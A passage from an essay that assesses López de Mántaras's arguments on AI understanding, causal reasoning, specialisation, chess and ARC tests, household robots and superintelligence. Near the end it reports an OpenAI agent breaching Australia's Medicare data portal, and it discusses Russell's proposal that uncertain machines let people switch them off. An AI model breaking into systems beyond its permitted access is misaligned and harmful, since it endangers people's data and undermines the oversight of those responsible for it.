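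This removes the contradiction, but only by ruling out the iCub work as a step towards machine understanding, though it may still be a good way to build useful robots. The essay also gives little reason to think that only living things can be conscious, except that all known examples are alive and that brains differ from computers in some ways. Searle's argument has a similar gap. He said that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's but didn't say what they were, and Liz Gutiérrez, in *Simulando a Searle*, objects that his use of "cause" and "causal powers" is very ambiguous.

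### Sunrise and cockcrow

López de Mántaras's remaining reason is that deep learning detects correlations but not causes, an argument that does not depend on life or consciousness. In 2020 he cited Pearl and Adnan Darwiche, both of the University of California, Los Angeles, for this claim. He wrote that a deep learning system cannot learn that the sunrise makes the cock crow and not the other way round.

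To illustrate the difficulty, suppose someone watches ten half-hours around dawn on many days and records whether the sun rose and whether the cock crowed in each.

| Share of half-hours | Cock crows | Cock silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun rises | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Sun does not rise | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| Total | 18% | 82% | 100% |

Perhaps sunrise causes crowing. The sun rises in 10% of the half-hours, and the cock crows in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Or perhaps crowing causes sunrise. The cock crows in 18% of the half-hours, and the sun rises in 50% of those and about 1% of the rest. Both accounts produce every number in the table, so watching for another thousand days would not show which is right. For the top left cell, for instance, 0.10 × 0.90 and 0.18 × 0.50 both equal 0.09.

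To find out which causes the other, someone has to intervene, for example by making the cock crow in half-hours picked at random. The sun will still rise in only 10% of those half-hours if sunrise causes crowing, but in 50% if crowing causes sunrise. Pearl writes this probability as P(sunrise | do(crow)) to distinguish it from P(sunrise | crow), which is 50% in the table whichever account is true.

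(Real cocks are a little more complicated. They often crow before dawn, and Tsuyoshi Shimmura and Takashi Yoshimura found in 2013 that they keep a roughly daily rhythm even in constant dim light. An internal clock, which daylight keeps on time, is responsible. A system that assumed causes always come first would therefore get this example backwards.)

So there is a real limit on what anyone can learn from passive observation. In 2022, and again a year later, López de Mántaras wrongly explained this limit by saying that deep-learning systems can learn only "symmetric" mathematical functions. A function of two inputs is symmetric if swapping them makes no difference, as in addition. Neural networks can easily learn subtraction, which is not symmetric, and a translation program has to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Correlation is symmetric, in that sunrise is exactly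 as correlated with crowing as crowing is with sunrise. The limit comes from the data and would apply equally to a human statistician who had only the table.

It also doesn't apply to every deep-learning system. In reinforcement learning, as López de Mántaras himself explains in the 2020 essay, a program tries actions and learns from their consequences. AlphaGo Zero learnt Go this way, so it was intervening in its world, though that world was tiny.

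Language models are a different case again, because most of their data is text written by people. Those people have done experiments, or heard about them, and they write down the results. A model can learn from many texts that sunrise makes cocks crow, which is how most city dwellers learnt it too. Pearl himself said in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News* that the people who write the texts already have causal models of the world, and that a program can take the information from the texts.

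Two experiments from that year tested language models on cause and effect. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. It was right 97% of the time from the names alone, though the pairs came from a public collection that it had probably seen. Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave seventeen models abstract variables, stated which were correlated, and asked what followed about their causes. The models did little better than guessing. These results suggest that language models at the time could repeat causal knowledge that people had already found, but were poor at working out causes from correlations. The second task is a matter of logic, though, so a newer model could get better at it without any physical experience of the world.

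## Are AI systems still specialised, and does superintelligence remain remote?

López de Mántaras's claim that AI is specialised is the easiest of the three to check, and for decades it was a fair description of the field. In 2018 he illustrated it with chess programs that play at master level but cannot play draughts. A computer needs a different program to play draughts, whereas a person learning the game can use some of their knowledge of chess.

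López de Mántaras argued in 2020 that DeepMind's AlphaZero was still specialised, although it used one general method to learn chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It had to train a separate neural network from scratch for each game, and each resulting player was as narrow as an ordinary chess program. AlphaZero could not apply anything it had learnt from shogi to chess, even though the two games are similar.

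López de Mántaras also points to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases an old skill. In 2022 he wrote that if a network learns Go and then trains on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs, it will tell cats from dogs perfectly but no longer be able to play Go. This happens because the network stores both skills in the same connection strengths, and training on the pictures adjusts them to reduce mistakes about cats and dogs without preserving the values needed for Go. He took this as proof that such systems do not really learn anything, at least in the human sense. That goes too far, because the network had learnt to play Go before it lost the skill.

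The chess and AlphaZero examples still hold for those programs but no longer describe AI in general. Developers can largely avoid forgetting by mixing many tasks together during training, so that the network keeps training on all of them. In 2022 DeepMind did this with Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Language models are broader still, and the same chatbot can play chess and draughts, translate a letter and fix a program. López de Mántaras was slow to adjust to this. In his 2023 essay for Barcelona City Council, he wrote that each AI can perform only a single task effectively, but soon afterwards he gave the example of generative AI, which he described as able to process language, music, images and video.

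Forgetting remains a problem when developers add a skill to a finished model. Yun Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that language models with one to seven billion parameters lost older abilities when trained on a series of new tasks. López de Mántaras wants systems that keep learning throughout their existence, and a chatbot whose connection strengths stay fixed after release does not do that.

He could also reply that a system may do a thousand things only because it was trained on a thousand things. He values transfer, which his group demonstrated in 2015. They taught one robot to balance a double pendulum, then passed its knowledge to a second robot, which helped the second robot learn to walk in less time. His altered chess test addresses whether language models can carry a skill over to an unfamiliar task, which is a harder question than whether they have many skills.

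### The altered chess test

In his 2024 slides, López de Mántaras presents this chess test as settling whether language models reason or merely recite. GPT-4 had to judge whether openings were legal, and one of them included a bishop moving from f1 to e2, which is allowed. When the knights and bishops swap starting squares, the move becomes illegal because the piece on f1 is now a knight, and knights can't move that way.

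His figures of 90% before the swap and 54% after it are rounded from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 400 openings, half of them legal. GPT-4 scored 87.8% before the swap and 53.6% after it when told to think step by step, and 73.8% and 50.0% without that instruction. Random guessing on 400 questions would reach 53.6% about one time in twelve. GPT-4 correctly answered every question about where the knights and bishops now stood, so it had not misread the instructions but failed to apply the new arrangement to the openings.

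But chess was one of eleven tasks, and one of the worst for GPT-4. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the others, again with step-by-step thinking.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
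| Predicting a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | English with a different word order | 76.0% | 66.0–70.0% |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Locating three objects in a room | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% |
| Locating three objects in a room | All directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |

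The addition result is low but far above chance. Wu and colleagues chose sums whose answers differ in base 9 and base 10, so a model that recited base-10 answers would have scored zero. When they gave GPT-4 sixteen worked examples, it scored 88.4%. The logic result also poses a difficulty for López de Mántaras's argument, since GPT-4 usually reached the right conclusion even when that conclusion contradicted common sense.

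There is also good evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. On four-digit sums, it was right 83.4% of the time in base 10 and 14.6% of the time in base 9.

Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that GPT-4 did some of each. López de Mántaras used their most one-sided result to answer an either/or question that they had rejected. The study did not test people, who might also do badly if they had to answer quickly, though Wu and colleagues expected that people could adapt with enough time.

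### Newer models in unfamiliar positions

The closest test of more recent models uses the normal rules of chess but increasingly strange positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions had each occurred at least a thousand times in a database of master games. The researchers produced another third by playing twenty random half-moves from the start, and the rest by placing pieces on the board at random.

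| Share of moves that were illegal | Well-known positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

A knight moves the same way wherever it stands, so a player who had fully learnt the rules should not break them more often because the board looks odd. (Claude's figures include many answers that were not valid chess notation, but the overall pattern was the same when Pleiss and colleagues scored the moves in a second notation.) Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess network, made no illegal moves. The narrow system was much more reliable than the broad ones, which gives some support to López de Mántaras's recent preference for specific tools.

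However, Pleiss and colleagues ran Gemini and Claude at their lowest reasoning settings, so the models did little reasoning before answering. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with more reasoning. They measured how much each move lost in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. In the scattered positions, extra reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss from about 850 to about 300. So at most 30% of its moves can have been illegal, compared with at least 70% before. An average loss of 300 is still very poor play, roughly equal to giving away a knight on every move.

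Other tests from late 2025 found similar weaknesses. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which changes the rules of arithmetic, even the strongest models tested sometimes gave the ordinary answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a chess position in which White was losing badly. When the researchers swapped the colours, White should have been winning by about as much, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the same evaluation as before. In *Game Arena* (2026), a competition in which language models play one another, a model gets no list of legal moves and loses the game after four illegal attempts at a move. This rule suggests that the models still can't be relied on to play legal moves.

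These results partly support López de Mántaras, because they show that language models rely on familiarity more than a person who knows the rules would need to. They do not support his stronger conclusion that the models never reason, since extra reasoning greatly improved performance even where there was little to remember.

### Problems with no answer to recite

Chess is an imperfect test of whether a model is reciting its training data, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what that data contains. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem by putting players in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%. Pleiss and colleagues cite that result as evidence that models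 generalise poorly.

It was out of date within eight months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The standard figure is fairer for comparing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". Developers may have trained their models on similar games in the meantime, which would make the environments more familiar. Even so, the test requires learning the rules of a new game by playing it, which López de Mántaras said these systems could not do.

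Mathematics is an even clearer case, because nobody can recite the proof of an open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture is about puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one fixes the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One consequence is that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is also NP-hard.

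In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. López de Mántaras could classify the proof as another specialised success, since his 2024 slides already list theorem proving under specialised AI. But a completely new construction would still contradict the idea that such systems only paraphrase what they have read.

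AI systems are much less impressive at everyday research. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

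The two results are compatible. A proof checker can reject any number of bad attempts and confirm a correct one, so a system needs to succeed only once. No comparable check exists for deciding which finding in a report matters most. Epoch AI's study therefore fits López de Mántaras's complaint about recycled ideas much better than the proof does, but it describes how models usually work on open-ended tasks, not the most they can do.

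### Loading the dishwasher

López de Mántaras's best example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines is loading a dishwasher, which he discussed in 2020. A household robot would have to recognise plates and glasses among the napkins, newspapers, phones and scraps of food on the table, find others hidden in a pile in the sink, and judge how fragile each thing is. Learning by trial and error in a real kitchen would break thousands of dishes, so he thought the robot would have to learn in a simulated one. But the simulation would have to include the physics of every object and surprises such as a child running in. He wrote that absolutely nobody in AI knew how to solve these problems.

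Robots have since made a good deal of progress:

- In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controlled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The jobs included putting dishes in a sink.
- In September 2025 another American company, Figure, showed its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. It used the same kind of network that had already learnt to fold towels and sort parcels, with new training data.
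- In January 2026 Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. This took about four minutes, and the company said nobody had helped.

The engineers mostly avoided his dilemma by using a method he had not considered. People demonstrated the tasks, often by steering the robots remotely, and the networks learnt to imitate them. This meant the robots did not have to break thousands of plates while learning, and the engineers did not have to simulate a whole kitchen perfectly.

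But a company's video of one kitchen doesn't show how often the robot fails. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's household robot Neo in October 2025, it took five minutes to load three items, and a person was controlling it. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of fifty household tasks in simulated homes, the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. López de Mántaras was right that housework is much harder for machines than it looks. His "nobody knows how" no longer applies to loading a dishwasher, though it may still apply to doing so reliably in any home with children running about.

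### "Stupid" machines and superintelligent ones

López de Mántaras has long argued that people should worry about how they use today's limited machines rather than about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. In 2020 he wrote that people who believe in a coming takeover by superior machines confuse science with science fiction. He saw the real danger in people handing important decisions to "stupid" devices, such as facial recognition, programs that predict for judges whether an offender will commit another crime, and autonomous weapons. In 2022 he added that the problem is Dr Frankenstein, not his monster.

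López de Mántaras's reasons for thinking superintelligence is remote are weaker than his list of present dangers. In 2018 he argued that predictions of superintelligence within twenty years had little foundation, because artificial neural networks leave out glial cells, which he said make up 90% of the brain's cells. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues had found in 2009 that the share is about half. The omission matters only if a superintelligence has to copy the brain, and he argued in the same article that machine intelligence will always differ from ours. His main reason was that AI was specialised and lacked common sense, and the evidence for both has weakened. He also admitted in 2020 that he could not imagine what advances general AI with a body would need, so he could not be sure that they were far away.

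López de Mántaras also does not think that general AI would be safe. He argues that complex minds develop through a body's interactions with its surroundings. Since machines will have different bodies or none, and probably no human upbringing, he concludes that their intelligence would be alien to human values and needs. He agrees with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that no machine should make completely autonomous decisions or give advice that calls for human wisdom.

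He also discusses a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for what to do if general AI arrives. Machines would learn what people want by observing their choices, but remain uncertain about it, so that they ask before acting and let people switch them off. If a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of having a value of 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of having a value of −10, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can switch the machine off in time, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine that was certain the plan was good would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by letting her decide. The proposal depends on the owner judging correctly and on the machine working out why people choose as they do. The second requirement is hard to reconcile with López de Mántaras's view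 that machines understand nothing, unless the machine only needs to predict people's wishes well enough to be useful.

The contrast between stupid machines and superintelligent ones relies on two meanings of "stupid". A face-recognition system that picks out the wrong person is stupid in the ordinary sense that it does its job badly. But López de Mántaras also calls machines stupid because they understand nothing, however well they perform. He accepts that a general AI need not have a mind, which leaves open the possibility that a machine without one could surpass people at every task. Such a superintelligence would be "stupid" in his second sense but could still be extremely dangerous.

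A recent incident shows how little the harm from an AI system depends on its understanding. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Breaking into a protected system takes skill, and the breach would have been just as serious if the agent had not understood what Medicare was.

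López de Mántaras can fairly call this a present danger that did not require superintelligence. A company caused it by trusting its system too much and leaving others uninformed for months. But the agent was dangerous because of what it could do, and a more capable agent with the same fault could do more damage. In his 2023 essay he wrote that AI will never have intentions and that people are the moral agents, which may settle who is to blame but does not make the agent easier to control.

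The same essay suggested that apocalyptic talk may distract people from present problems such as surveillance, bias and the power of a few companies. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured only public opinion, so talk of catastrophe might still distract lawmakers.
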